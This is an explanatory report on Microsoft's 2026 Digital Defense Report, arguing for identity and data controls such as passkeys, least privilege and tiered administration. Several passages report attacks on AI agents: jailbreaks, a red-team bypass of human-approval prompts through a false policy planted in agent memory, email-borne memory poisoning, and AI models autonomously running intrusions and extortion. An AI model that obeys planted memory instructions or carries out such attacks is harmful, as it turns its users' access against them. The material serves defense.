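# Identity and data governance as Microsoft's recommended defenses against AI-fueled cyberattacks (October 2026)

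## Microsoft's 2026 report and the terms it uses

The Microsoft Digital Defense Report is Microsoft's annual survey of cyberattacks and the defenses against them, based on its own products, investigations and tests. The 2026 edition appeared on 1 October 2026. Rowe, in *Digital report*, counted the 2025 edition as the sixth, which would make this one the seventh. Microsoft's broad argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) has made attacks faster, cheaper and easier to automate, mostly along routes that attackers already used.

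Microsoft (2026) advises organizations to protect sign-in with methods that a fake website cannot defeat, and to tightly limit what each account may do, whether it belongs to a person or a program. It also advises them to let fewer people and systems reach sensitive data, and to govern how people and AI tools find, use and share it.

The pairing of identity and data governance became prominent through a 2 October headline in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026). Other coverage of the same report had a different emphasis. Coker (2026), in *Infosecurity Magazine*, led with the speed of attackers once they are inside, and *UK faces the most state-sponsored cyberattacks in Europe* (Collins, 2026) led with Britain. Microsoft's list of ten takeaways puts identity fourth and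 data seventh, and no heading in the report's table of contents mentions data. The pairing is one journalist's reading of a long document, but it is a fair one, partly because the first step of the plan in the opening statement is to strengthen security foundations and protect data.

Terrell Cox, a corporate vice president and deputy chief information security officer, and Mike Yeh, a vice president and deputy general counsel, signed that opening statement. Cox's launch post on Microsoft's security blog, *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (2026), came out the same day, as did a ten-minute web version by two other executives, Tanmay Ganacharya and Wes Malaby. Quotations should identify which text they come from, because the wording differs. According to the opening statement, AI has compressed "the security cycle" from days to minutes. According to the web version, Microsoft's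 *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), AI is compressing portions of the attack chain from days to seconds. Neither sentence defines where the interval starts or ends, so neither can be used as a measurement.

The full report is 103 pages long, according to Ctrl+Alt+Azure, a podcast for cloud administrators (*Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*, 2026). It has an introduction with ten priorities and ten takeaways, four chapters on AI, the threat landscape, cybercrime and resilience, a glossary, and references. It discusses identity mainly in the cybercrime chapter. Unless a passage gives other dates, the report covers July 2025 through June 2026 and compares that period with the previous twelve months. Figures from the 2025 and 2026 editions are easy to confuse because a Microsoft brochure promoting the 2025 edition has a 2026 copyright date (Microsoft, 2026).

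### What Microsoft can see

The first number Microsoft (2026) gives is its daily count of security signals, which is more than 165 trillion, or almost two billion a second. A signal is a record that a product or service sends back of an event, such as a sign-in, an email delivery or a program starting on a laptop. Nearly all signals record ordinary work. Comparing them is useful because an event that looks harmless on one machine may look suspicious when it also occurs at forty companies in an afternoon.

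Identity risk detections, which average about 31 million a day, are a much narrower count. Each one records that software flagged a sign-in or an account as suspicious, perhaps because the password appeared in a stolen collection or because one person seems to have signed in from two continents within an hour. A detection doesn't necessarily mean that someone broke in, since legitimate travel can also trigger one. The software also misses attackers who behave enough like the real employee.

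These totals are a poor measure of the number of attacks. The previous edition, *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* (Strazdina, 2025), reported 100 trillion signals and 38 million identity risk detections a day. Over the year, signals rose by about 65% while detections fell by about 18%, so they cannot both measure the volume of attacks. New customers, new products and revised detection rules all change such counts, even when attackers' behavior stays the same.

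Microsoft's data also depends on where it has sensors. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), a practitioner's commentary on the previous edition, gives the example of a hypothetical email security vendor, whose logs would naturally be full of email attacks. Microsoft runs sign-in, email and cloud services for many organizations, so it sees attacks on those services in detail. It sees less of what happens on a factory's control equipment or in a rival's cloud. This would skew the data even if Microsoft had no interest in selling the remedies.

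Percentages drawn from signals need the same care. In *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*, Alex Zold of Microsoft (2026) relays the report's breakdown of attack activity against AI workloads on Azure, the company's cloud platform. Malicious link injection made up 52%, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These figures cover attempts that Microsoft observed against one kind of system on one platform. They don't measure how many attempts succeeded or how much harm followed. The 10% share therefore doesn't show that identity is a minor problem, since a single stolen administrator account can do more harm than many malicious links.

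Incident response cases provide details that the counts lack. An organization that discovers a breach may call in outside investigators, such as Microsoft's incident response team, who use logs and disk images to reconstruct how the attackers got in and what they did next. Such a case can establish the order of events and show which missing control would have interrupted them. These cases are poor evidence of how common any attack method or security gap is, because they include only organizations that noticed a breach and asked for help. Even the best investigations leave some facts unknown. Strazdina's figure that extortion and ransomware drove over 52% of attacks applies only to attacks "with known motivations", and defenders may evict an attacker before the motive becomes clear.

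Red team exercises, by contrast, can prove that an attack works but not how often criminals use it. A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, to find the weak points before someone else does. Many AI products, for instance, pause and ask a person to approve a risky action, but Microsoft's red team saw people ignore those prompts. It also saw attacks bypass the prompts through a false policy planted in the product's memory. These findings show that human approval is not a complete safeguard.

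Laboratory tests of AI models have a similar limit. In the spring of 2026 two models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The network had no defenders, so the tests show that the models could carry out the steps in sequence, but not whether they could have got past a security team. Answering that requires real cases, which Microsoft's cheat sheet describes as few. It dates the first documented automated ransomware extortion to early July 2026, just after the reporting period closed, and reports that people still meaningfully directed most of the complex intrusions Microsoft observed.

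### Signing in and being allowed

Most identity and data security terms describe what happens when an employee opens a file. Suppose Dana, a payroll clerk, wants to open this month's salary spreadsheet from her company's cloud storage.

First, Dana has to prove who she is. The storage service sends her browser to a central sign-in system, where she enters her password and confirms the attempt on her phone. Specialists call this step authentication. In security terms, her identity is the account that the sign-in system recognizes, an entry in a directory to which the company can grant access. Usually only Dana uses her identity, but someone else can use it too, and much of computer crime depends on that.

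The sign-in system then issues an access token, a temporary credential that names her account, the service it works for and the time it expires. Her browser sends the token with every request, so she does not have to sign in again for each file. Most tokens work for anyone who presents them, so a thief who copies Dana's token does not need her password or phone. A token can also remain valid after the company decides to end a user's access. If the company dismisses Dana at noon and her token expires at one o'clock, she may be able to open the files for another hour. This delay is called revocation latency.

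Now that Dana has proved who she is, the storage service checks her account against the permissions on the spreadsheet and opens it because the payroll group may read it. This second step is authorization, the decision about what an identity may do. If she tries to open the folder for a planned merger, the service refuses, even though her sign-in is still valid. An attacker who signs in as Dana is dangerous because they gain every permission she has, including any she has never used.

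For that reason security staff try to apply least privilege, giving each identity only the access its work requires. Dana needs to read the salary file but may not need to edit it. She does not need last decade's personnel records, though she may well still have access to them if she once worked in that department and nobody removed the permission.

Microsoft calls identity the "primary control plane for defense". A control plane is the layer of a system where administrators decide access and settings for everything else, such as who belongs to a company's payroll group. Microsoft uses the term a little loosely, to mean that one decision about an account takes effect in every system that relies on that account. An attacker who captures an administrator's account can add a new account to the payroll group or reset a payroll employee's password, without stealing anything from the employee.

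A non-human identity is an account that an application, service, script or AI agent uses. For example, the backup program that copies the salary spreadsheet each night signs in under its own account. The program cannot confirm a sign-in on a phone, so it typically relies on a stored secret or a certificate, and anyone who finds the secret can sign in as the program.

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, often across several systems. Dana might ask one to explain why overtime costs rose in March. Unlike the backup program, which does the same thing every night, the agent works out its own steps. It may search the storage, open a dozen files, query the time-recording system and draft an email. If it uses Dana's token, it can reach whatever Dana can reach, and the logs may show only unusually high activity by Dana. Microsoft therefore recommends that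 each agent have its own identity and a named person responsible for it.

Data governance starts with the data rather than the account. It means knowing what data an organization holds and controlling who and what may find, use and share it. Suppose a manager created a link to the salary file that works for anyone in the company. Four thousand people can now read the salaries, even though everyone's own permissions are correct. This is called oversharing, and a review of accounts alone could easily miss it. Someone has to look at the file itself, or software has to recognize what is in it and attach a sensitivity label, which records how confidential the file is and can trigger protections such as encryption.

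### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers commonly gain initial access, steal credentials, move to other systems, and then steal data. AI has so far changed this sequence little. Microsoft's red team holds that AI makes existing paths easier to find and exploit, without creating a new class of attack. The sequence can therefore still be used to show where each control acts.

Initial access is an attacker's first entry into a system. Dana might receive a message that links to a copy of her company's sign-in page, or she might follow instructions on a web page to paste a command into her own computer, a trick called ClickFix. Identity controls can protect her from the copied page because some sign-in methods work only with the genuine site, leaving her nothing to give away on the copy. They do much less against the pasted command, and nothing against an attacker who enters through a flaw in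 an unpatched web server, which is how the AI-run intrusions that Microsoft observed consistently began. Data controls don't apply at this stage.

Credential theft comes next. Malicious software on Dana's laptop can copy saved passwords and live tokens, and an attacker who already has access to her account may try to keep it permanently. Identity controls counter these threats by shortening the life of tokens, rejecting tokens used on unfamiliar machines, and restricting who can add a new sign-in method to an account.

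From Dana's laptop, the attacker's obvious next goal is an administrator's account, which gives access to the control plane. Least privilege limits what her account can reach. Companies can also use tiered administration, which separates administrator accounts by the importance of what they control. An attacker who captures an account that manages laptops then cannot use it to reach the one that manages the sign-in system.

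An attacker in cloud services may not need to move between machines. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) described a campaign that used passkeys as bait. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces the password, and Microsoft recommends its use. After tricking their way into an account, the attackers used its multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, to keep their access. They surveyed the organization through Microsoft Graph, the interface that lets software query a company's users, mail and files. They then accessed email and Microsoft's file-storage services, SharePoint and OneDrive. Each service received the requests from an account that was authorized to use it.

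The last stage is data theft, often followed by a ransom demand. In the 2025 edition, Strazdina reported that attackers aimed to steal data in 80% of incidents. Identity controls still help at this stage, since a company that notices the intrusion can disable the account, but data controls now matter more. Permissions limit what the stolen account can open, encryption can make a copied file useless outside the company, and monitoring can raise an alarm when a payroll clerk downloads nine thousand documents at two in the morning. The company has to do most of that work before the attacker arrives. If nobody has found the manager's company-wide link by then, a search for "salary" from any employee's account will bring up the spreadsheet.

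## Why Microsoft puts identity and data first

Identity and data do not literally come first on Microsoft's list of ten takeaways. In plain words, the list runs:

1. AI shortens attacks and makes advanced ones cheaper, though it can also speed up defense.
2. Attackers already target AI systems themselves.
3. People remain a heavily exploited way in.
4. Identity is the primary control plane for defense.
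5. Defenders should share threat intelligence and compare signals across their systems.
6. The biggest threats of the coming year are tampering with open-source software, attacks on the devices that connect a network to the internet, and attackers' use of AI.
7. Protecting data matters more as AI widens access to it.
8. Defenders should look for weaknesses continuously instead of waiting for incidents.
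9. National and international policy will shape cybersecurity.
10. Organizations should plan for resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it.

These conclusions are separate from the ten security priorities on the preceding page of the full report. The first three describe threats. The item on identity is the first to name specific controls: phishing-resistant sign-in, careful upkeep of accounts, tiered administration and strict enforcement of privileged access. Microsoft calls them "the best safeguards against cyber attacks", the strongest endorsement in the list. Microsoft also says data protection has become "more crucial than ever", which compares its importance now with the past but doesn't rank it against other work.

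The phrase "primary control plane" describes how much depends on accounts. It does not make them the first job on the schedule.

Microsoft's opening statement lays out a three-part plan, which is the nearest thing to a schedule. Under the plan, organizations should get ready for AI by strengthening security foundations and protecting data, secure their AI systems, and defend with AI by connecting signals and speeding up investigations. The first part mentions data by name but not identity, although accounts and permissions are an obvious part of any security foundation. Microsoft does not tell organizations in the statement to finish one part before starting the next.

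Other material from Microsoft favors identity over data. The report's chapter on cybercrime opens with a section called "Identity is at the center of modern cyber risk". N2K CyberWire's *Inside this year's Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (2026), the show notes for a Microsoft podcast, lists three lessons from the report, none of them about data governance. One is that identity protection and phishing-resistant sign-in remain critical. The other two concern the speed of AI-assisted attacks and defenders' own need for AI.

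The tenth takeaway on the web page contains what reads like a drafting note that somebody forgot to delete. According to the note, the takeaway is worded to keep resilience from competing with identity, data, secure foundations and the three-part plan for "primary" status. This suggests that at least one person working on the page considered identity and data candidates for that status. It is weak evidence of Microsoft's intentions, because it may reflect a single editor's view and it puts secure foundations and the three-part plan on the same level as identity and data.

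### The case for setting limits in advance

The argument for identity combines three claims: AI speeds up known attack methods without adding a new class of attack, those methods work largely because accounts have more access than they need, and faster attacks leave defenders less time to react. If all three are true, the limits an organization sets before an attack become more valuable relative to anything it does during one.

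Suppose an attacker takes over Dana's account, and her company's security staff need four hours to notice the alert, confirm it and disable the account. That is fast enough to stop an attacker who needs three days to find and copy anything valuable, but not one who needs twenty minutes. But if Dana's account cannot open the folder for the planned merger, the attacker cannot use it to copy that folder, however slowly the staff respond.

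In a passage that Coker quotes, Microsoft says of AI-assisted techniques that "none of these represent new attack methods" and that the problem is their scale and speed. In a heading in the web version, Microsoft (2026) describes new technology as "amplifying old paths to compromise".

The claim holds better for attacks that use AI than for attacks on AI. Microsoft's second takeaway concerns attacks on AI, some of which have no close equivalent in older software. For example, an attacker can put text in an email that an AI agent reads, stores, and treats as guidance in later tasks. Specialists call this memory poisoning, and according to Microsoft's cheat sheet, email is the main route the red team has observed.

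Someone who takes control of an agent can use whatever access the agent already has. Coker reports Microsoft's warning that the attacker inherits the trust that other services place in the agent, along with its access to the control plane. The method of attack may be new, but the harm still depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do, so the argument for putting identity and data first largely holds.

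The main evidence for the claim about excess access is a remark that Coker quotes from the report: "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI." Microsoft describes the underlying problem as an old one that red teams know well, "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Standing access is permission that an account holds even when no one is using it. An administrator who can reset any password in the company at any hour has standing access, even if she resets only two a month.

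The remark carries some weight because these specialists break into systems for a living and have no obvious reason to play down AI. It is a judgment from experience, though, and does not quantify "most." The word "there" also restricts it to one area of the red team's work. Coker places the quotation after a passage on AI agents and identity. If "there" refers to that area, the red team mostly exploits old mistakes even in the newest systems, but the remark would be weaker evidence about attacks elsewhere.

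Removing excess access also has limits. Dana needs the salary spreadsheet to do her job, so an attacker with her account can open it even if the company has removed every permission she doesn't need. Least privilege reduces what an attacker gains from an average account, but it does little for the accounts of people whose jobs involve the most sensitive material, and those accounts need other protection.

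One could accept all three claims and conclude instead that, if attacks run at machine speed, organizations should perhaps spend their money on defenses that respond just as fast. Microsoft also recommends such defenses, in the third part of its plan and in the takeaway on comparing signals, which it calls one of the most powerful levers a defender has.

Limiting access first still makes sense. An automated defense has to detect an attack before it can respond, and an attacker who uses a real account within its permissions leaves few signs. The defense also often responds through the account system, by disabling an account or cancelling its tokens, so weaknesses in that system weaken the response too. These are reasons to do the identity work early, but they don't establish that identity deserves a larger budget than detection.

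### The evidence on speed

Microsoft's most specific claim about speed concerns what attackers do after they break in. They look for credentials, move to other systems and copy data out. According to Coker's account of the report, AI has cut the time this takes from days to minutes. The claim covers specific steps, unlike the opening statement's phrase about "the security cycle", but it comes without a number of cases, an average, or a comparison between attackers who used AI and those who did not.

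The missing comparison matters because factors other than AI could also make attackers faster. Microsoft's opening statement describes a criminal economy in which some groups steal credentials, others sell access to companies they have already entered, and others run the ransomware. Microsoft says this specialization makes crime more efficient. Whether or not it uses AI, a ransomware group that buys access can skip steps it once had to carry out itself.

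Attack speeds are less dramatic when measured between clear start and end points. The ransomware group Storm-1175, an example in Microsoft's cheat sheet, took 24 hours in its fastest case, rather than minutes, to go from exploiting a flaw in a web-facing system to deploying the Medusa ransomware. The cheat sheet does not attribute this speed to AI. A day is still short enough to cause trouble for a company whose security staff don't read alerts between Friday afternoon and Monday.

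The cheat sheet also covers containers, which are packaged programs that companies run in the cloud. The median time between a container starting and the first attempt to exploit it is 5.3 hours, which shows that attackers scan for new targets almost constantly. The figure doesn't measure whether those attempts succeed or how quickly attackers move once inside.

Evidence that AI can run an entire attack has grown in stages. Between September and November 2025, according to the cheat sheet, AI helped orchestrate an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported. Between April and June 2026, models completed whole attacks in laboratories, and increasingly complex real attacks followed in July.

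Microsoft cites laboratory results from more than one tester. Besides the 32-step attack that Mythos and GPT-5.5 each completed, it cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

These tests partly support the claim about speed, because a model that carries out the steps of an attack in sequence avoids the pauses a human attacker takes to read results, look things up and sleep. But they count completed steps on a single network, so they don't show how much access limits would slow the model down. A more direct test of Microsoft's advice would run the same model against the same network twice, once with ordinary permissions and once without standing access, and compare how far it got.

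The capability is also likely to spread. The cheat sheet puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks. If that gap holds, open-weight models will match the spring 2026 laboratory results between November 2026 and January 2027. Criminals who run a model on their own machines have no provider that could notice and close their account.

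The automated extortion attack of early July 2026 is the clearest example outside a laboratory. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named it JADEPUFFER. Coker presents it as a sign that attackers are starting to move to fully autonomous operations. Microsoft has since seen other AI-run intrusions that share elements with it.

JADEPUFFER and similar threats support only part of Microsoft's advice. The intrusions Microsoft observed began at unpatched services, so a better sign-in method would not have prevented them. Accounts became important later in the attacks. For JADEPUFFER, the cheat sheet links to a September Microsoft post whose title refers to agent-driven cloud attacks using compromised service principals, the accounts that applications use in Microsoft's cloud. Tighter limits on these accounts would restrict what an automated attacker could reach after getting in. To keep the attacker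 out, the organization would have had to patch or hide the exposed service.

Microsoft says that AI-run attacks also remain rare and that people still direct most complex intrusions. AI can nonetheless speed up attacks, because a human attacker can give a model one slow job, such as searching a stolen mailbox for passwords, and control the rest. But the case for access limits cannot rest on autonomous attacks already being common. WinFuture's *Microsoft warnt* (2026) reports the company's view that attackers currently benefit from AI faster than defenders do. That is a judgment about a trend, and the small number of AI-run attacks neither confirms nor refutes it.

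Of the three claims, the one about excess access therefore gives the most support for putting identity and data first. Red teams exploited standing access for years before attackers had capable AI. Even if the change from days to minutes were exaggerated, removing unnecessary permissions would still make an organization harder to steal from. The evidence on speed is a reason to remove them sooner.

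### How attackers got in

Figures on initial access offer another way to test the priority. If most intrusions began with a stolen sign-in, that would be a simple reason to start with identity. Coker gives these shares of incidents from Microsoft's data:

| Way in | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Does phishing-resistant sign-in block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7% | 23% | up 16 points | Often, if the message is after a password or code |
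| Public-facing applications | 15% | 24% | up 9 points | No, if the attacker exploits a software flaw |
| Social engineering | 15% | 7% | down 8 points | Sometimes |

Phishing means sending a deceptive message, usually an email, that gets someone to open a file or enter credentials on a fake page. A public-facing application is software that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a customer portal or a file-transfer server. An attacker who finds a flaw in one may not need help from any employee. Social engineering is the general term for manipulating people, including by phone or by posing as technical support.

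Coker writes that social engineering "overall" fell to 7%, yet phishing, normally a kind of social engineering, accounts for 23%. The figures are consistent only if Microsoft counts phishing separately from other social engineering. Together the two categories rose from 22% to 30%. Some of the increase in phishing could come from analysts labeling similar incidents differently, which would also help explain why the other category shrank.

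Coker suggests that generative AI partly explains the growth in phishing, because it can write convincing personal messages in bulk, and that AI tools for finding flaws probably contributed to the rise in attacks on applications. Both explanations are plausible, but the shares don't show whether they are right, because a share can also rise when something else declines. Microsoft says that malware on users' devices and exploit kits, which are ready-made packages for attacking software flaws, were the main ways in during earlier years. As those decline, every other category makes up more of the total, even if attackers send the same number of phishing emails.

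A single campaign can also change these numbers substantially. In incidents the security company Cisco Talos handled, public-facing applications peaked at 62% during a wave of attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint servers and fell to 18% in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). Much of that wave occurred during the period Microsoft's 2026 edition covers, so it may account for part of the rise to 24% in Microsoft's figures.

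Microsoft's figures for 2025 differ by source. The 2025 edition reported that 28% of breaches began with phishing or social engineering and 18% with unpatched web assets, while the new edition puts those 2025 shares at 22% and 15%. Virtualization Review cited a third set from the 2025 edition, with 11% for public-facing applications, 11% for valid accounts and 10% for social engineering. These figures probably cover different sets of incidents and use different definitions, so comparing numbers across editions may suggest a trend that does not exist.

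*Microsoft prévient et alerte* (Boero, 2026), a French news article, reports that nearly three quarters of intrusion attempts target people and their credentials. This is much larger than the 30% for phishing and social engineering, but the two figures need not conflict. Coker's three categories add up to 54% of incidents in 2026, and much of the rest could involve stolen passwords or people who ran malicious files themselves. Boero's figure also covers attempts rather than incidents. Because it combines people with credentials, it doesn't show how many attempts a better sign-in method would have stopped.

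The shares give only modest support for putting identity first. Phishing more than tripled its share in a year, which supports phishing-resistant sign-in. But phishing accounts for 23% and public-facing applications for 24%, so these numbers alone would equally justify starting with patching exposed software. Phishing-resistant sign-in would also stop less than the full 23%, because some phishing messages deliver malware without asking for a password.

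The better argument for identity is that attackers want accounts with more access once they are inside, whether they entered through an unpatched server or a phishing email. Measuring how often they use such accounts would require the share of intrusions in which attackers used a legitimate account at any stage and that account had permissions it did not need. Initial-access figures cannot show this because they record only the first step.

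### The argument for data

Data governance matters because attackers usually want data, and AI increases how much of it a single account can reach. Faster attacks also give defenders less time to stop attackers from copying it. Organizations should therefore reduce each account's access to sensitive data before an attacker steals the account.

The evidence on what attackers want is fairly strong but a year old. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, which accompanied the 2025 edition, reports that attackers sought to steal data in 80% of the incidents Microsoft's security teams investigated. That figure can include failed attempts, whereas the 2026 edition's key figure is for intrusions that "involved data theft", so a change between the two would not show that theft had become more or less common.

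In the 2025 edition, under the words "Attackers prioritize data theft", Microsoft also reported that attackers used at least one remote monitoring and management tool in 79% of ransomware cases. Technical staff use such tools to control computers from a distance. The figure could be mistaken for a rate of data theft, but it is more relevant to identity, since attackers were using tools that an organization may have installed for its own administrators.

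Attackers want data mostly for money. Attacks aimed only at espionage made up 4% in the previous edition, far fewer than extortion and ransomware. Stealing data gives an extortionist a second threat. A company with good backups can restore files that an attacker has encrypted, but it can't retrieve a stolen copy that the attacker threatens to publish. Limiting who can open the files helps against both threats.

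The claim that AI widens access refers more to what people can find than to what they are permitted to open. An employee may have permission to open forty thousand files, most of which she has never heard of. Before her company introduced an AI assistant, she had to know where to look to find a particular contract, which gave the files some protection. An assistant that searches with her permissions can find the contract in seconds from a vague question, whether the question comes from her or from someone who has stolen her account. This makes old mistakes in her permissions much easier to exploit.

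According to Microsoft's cheat sheet, malware called s1ngularity took over AI command-line tools that victims had installed on their own machines and used them to search for secrets, such as passwords and keys. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. The case shows that an intruder can use an AI tool with broad access to files as easily as its owner can. It does not show how much the AI added, because malware searched for passwords long before AI tools existed.

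AI also creates new collections of sensitive data. The cheat sheet describes malicious browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and harvested people's chatbot conversations, which often contain program code, descriptions of internal systems and credentials. The extensions were installed nearly 900,000 times and reached the accounts of more than 20,000 organizations. An installation doesn't prove that anything valuable leaked, but a company that restricts access to its source code can still lose control of it when a programmer pastes a page into a chatbot. A review of file permissions will never reveal that copy.

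Adoption figures suggest that the problem will grow. The cheat sheet reports that 88% of enterprises are experimenting with AI agents and that 82% of leaders plan wider use within 12 to 18 months. It also cites an industry projection of about 1.3 billion agents in use by 2028. These figures indicate how many organizations will have to decide what agents may read, but they do not measure harm. An experiment with one agent that reads only public documents counts the same as an experiment with an agent that can search every company mailbox.

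The evidence for prioritizing data is weaker than the evidence for prioritizing identity. It consists of an older figure about attackers' aims, a convincing account of how AI tools expose forgotten permissions, and a few cases. The difference may matter little in practice because Microsoft's recommendations overlap. Microsoft recommends least-privilege access in its takeaway on data and advises against unnecessary privileges in its takeaway on identity. Both measures reduce the number of sensitive files that one stolen account can open.

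## Securing employee and administrator accounts

Microsoft recommends four identity controls: phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (MFA), including passkeys; identity hygiene, which means regularly removing unneeded accounts and permissions; tiered administration; and strict enforcement of privileged access. Microsoft says attackers consistently exploit "unnecessary privileges, persistent access, and weak identity governance". Phishing-resistant MFA makes accounts harder to steal, and the other controls reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen account.

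Microsoft's order is also a practical one for introducing the controls. A company can strengthen sign-in for its most important accounts within weeks, whereas sorting out years of accumulated permissions takes much longer. Temporary administrator rights, part of the last control, are of little use if an impostor can sign in and request them.

### How a passkey works

Dana, the payroll clerk, signs in with a password and a confirmation on her phone. To replace both, she registers a passkey. Her phone creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. The private key can sign a message, and the public key can only check the signature. The phone sends the public key to the company's sign-in system, and a thief who steals it from there can't use it to sign in. The phone keeps the private key and records the address of the site the keys belong to.

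Each sign-in then takes five steps:

1. The sign-in system sends Dana's browser a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser checks the address of the page and looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
3. Dana unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint, her face or a PIN. The phone checks this itself and sends none of it to the site.
4. The phone uses the private key to sign a record containing the challenge and the site's address.
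5. The sign-in system checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and the address is its own. If everything matches, it issues an access token.

A passkey counts as multifactor authentication because Dana needs both the phone and a way to unlock it.

Suppose Dana still uses a password and a texted code, and clicks a link to a copy of the sign-in page whose address is wrong by one letter. She types her password, and the attacker's server immediately passes it to the real site, which texts her a code. She types the code into the fake page too, the server forwards it, and the real site issues a token to the attacker. This adversary-in-the-middle attack works because a six-digit code is valid wherever someone types it. A prompt on Dana's phone has the same weakness, since she would be approving a sign-in that the attacker had started. Attackers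 can also send prompts until a tired employee accepts one. SecurityBuzz's *When Credentials Become the Exploit* gives this as a reason to move to phishing-resistant methods.

With a passkey, the attack fails at the second step. The browser finds no passkey for the misspelled address and will not let the page use one that belongs to another address. The attacker can forward the real site's challenge, but Dana's phone will not sign it for the fake page. Dana doesn't have to notice the wrong letter, which is a large advantage now that criminals can rent a fully managed phishing kit for as little as $50, according to SpyCloud's *Phishing Pulse Report* (2026).

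### How much stronger sign-in helps

Most attacks on accounts are much cruder than this. In last year's edition, Microsoft broke down the identity attacks in its alerts from April to June 2025. The last two columns of the table below are inferred from how each sign-in method works.

| Type of attack | Share of identity attacks | Does a texted code stop it? | Does a passkey stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
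| Password guessing | Over 97% | Usually | Yes, if the account no longer accepts a password |
| Token theft by malware | 2.4% | No | No |
| Adversary-in-the-middle | 0.24% | No | Yes |
| Attacks on the sign-in infrastructure | 0.17% | No | No |
| Attacks on MFA itself | 0.003% | Sometimes | Usually |
| Tricking users into granting access to a malicious app | 0.0005% | No | No |

Password guessing includes password spraying, in which attackers try a few likely passwords on many accounts, and brute force, in which they try many passwords on one account. Microsoft found that 85% of the usernames targeted in spray attacks appeared in known credential leaks.

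Even a texted code stops most password-guessing attacks, because the attacker needs more than the correct password. A company should therefore add a second factor to any accounts protected only by a password before it gives passkeys to ordinary employees who already have a second factor. Such gaps are common among attacked organizations. Digiworld's *The battle against identity-related cyber threats in 2026* reports a finding by the security company Sophos that 59% of cases involved environments without MFA. ITECS's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* puts the number of cases at 661, from November 2024 through October 2025, and warns against treating them as a census of breaches. The cases also can't show how much MFA lowers the risk, because that would require a comparison with similar organizations that weren't breached.

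The best-known figure on that question is Microsoft's statement that MFA blocks over 99% of attacks, but the wording varies within the 2025 edition. One passage refers to "identity-based attacks" in general. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where token theft and adversary-in-the-middle attacks add up to 2.6%, since both get past ordinary MFA. Another passage refers only to attackers who already have a valid username and password, and this narrower claim is safer to repeat.

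In a spray attack on 12.2 million accounts described in the same edition, only 1.5% of sign-in attempts had the correct password and failed because of MFA. Microsoft attributes the low figure to how few of the accounts had MFA, but it also depends on how often the attackers had the right password. In 45% of attempts, they had a real username but the wrong password. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many attempts succeeded because the account had no MFA.

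Counting attempts also understates the danger of rarer attacks, since one stolen token may open a working session where a million password guesses may fail. According to Microsoft figures cited by Virtualization Review, attackers bypass MFA ten times as often by stealing tokens with malware as by using fake sign-in pages. The ratio is based on alerts rather than confirmed break-ins, but it is a good reason not to expect passkeys to solve the whole problem.

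All these Microsoft figures describe 2025. The closest figures from the 2026 edition are the 31 million identity risk detections a day, which cover every kind of suspicious activity, and the 23% that Coker reports for phishing, which is a share of incidents rather than attempts. Neither updates the 97%, which dates from the spring of 2025.

### Which passkey, and for whom

Passkeys differ mainly in where the private key is stored.

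| Form | Where the private key is | If the owner loses the device | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | In a small USB or contactless device | They use a spare key | The company has to buy keys, and people have to carry them |
| Device-bound passkey | In the security chip of one phone or laptop | They register a new passkey | More recovery requests |
| Synced passkey | In a password manager that copies it to the owner's other devices | They use another device | An attacker who takes over the password manager may get the passkey |

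Hardware keys, device-bound passkeys and synced passkeys all protect against fake sign-in pages. A hardware key or device-bound passkey is better for an administrator, because an attacker can't practically copy the private key and the company can often verify what kind of device holds it. A synced passkey's security also depends on how well the employee protects their password manager, which may be a personal account.

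For most employees that is a reasonable trade-off for convenience. Virtualization Review notes that Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organizations, now supports synced passkeys through any password manager, not only Microsoft's own Authenticator app, but it still expects the move to phishing-resistant sign-in to take years. Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft* mentions a finding that passkeys are twice as successful as other methods. If "successful" means that people complete the sign-in, the finding is a reason to expect fewer help desk calls, but it doesn't show how many attacks passkeys block.

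Administrators should enroll first, each with two hardware keys, because their accounts can do the most damage. Help-desk staff should come next, since anyone who can reset other people's sign-ins can take over their accounts. Executives, their assistants, and employees who approve payments or handle sensitive records should follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify* reports that more than a quarter of the phishing emails the security company Darktrace detected in 2025 targeted VIPs. VIPs are a small part of any workforce, so attackers are clearly singling them out.

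### Ways around a passkey

**Weaker fallback methods.** Few companies remove older sign-in methods as soon as they introduce passkeys. An attacker's page can then claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask an employee for a password and a texted code. If the real site still accepts those, the attacker can use them to sign in even though the employee has a passkey. Requiring a phishing-resistant method defends against this, but in most sign-in systems that is a separate setting from offering one. The company should also remove phone numbers as a sign-in method once people have a spare passkey, and block old email protocols that accept only a password.

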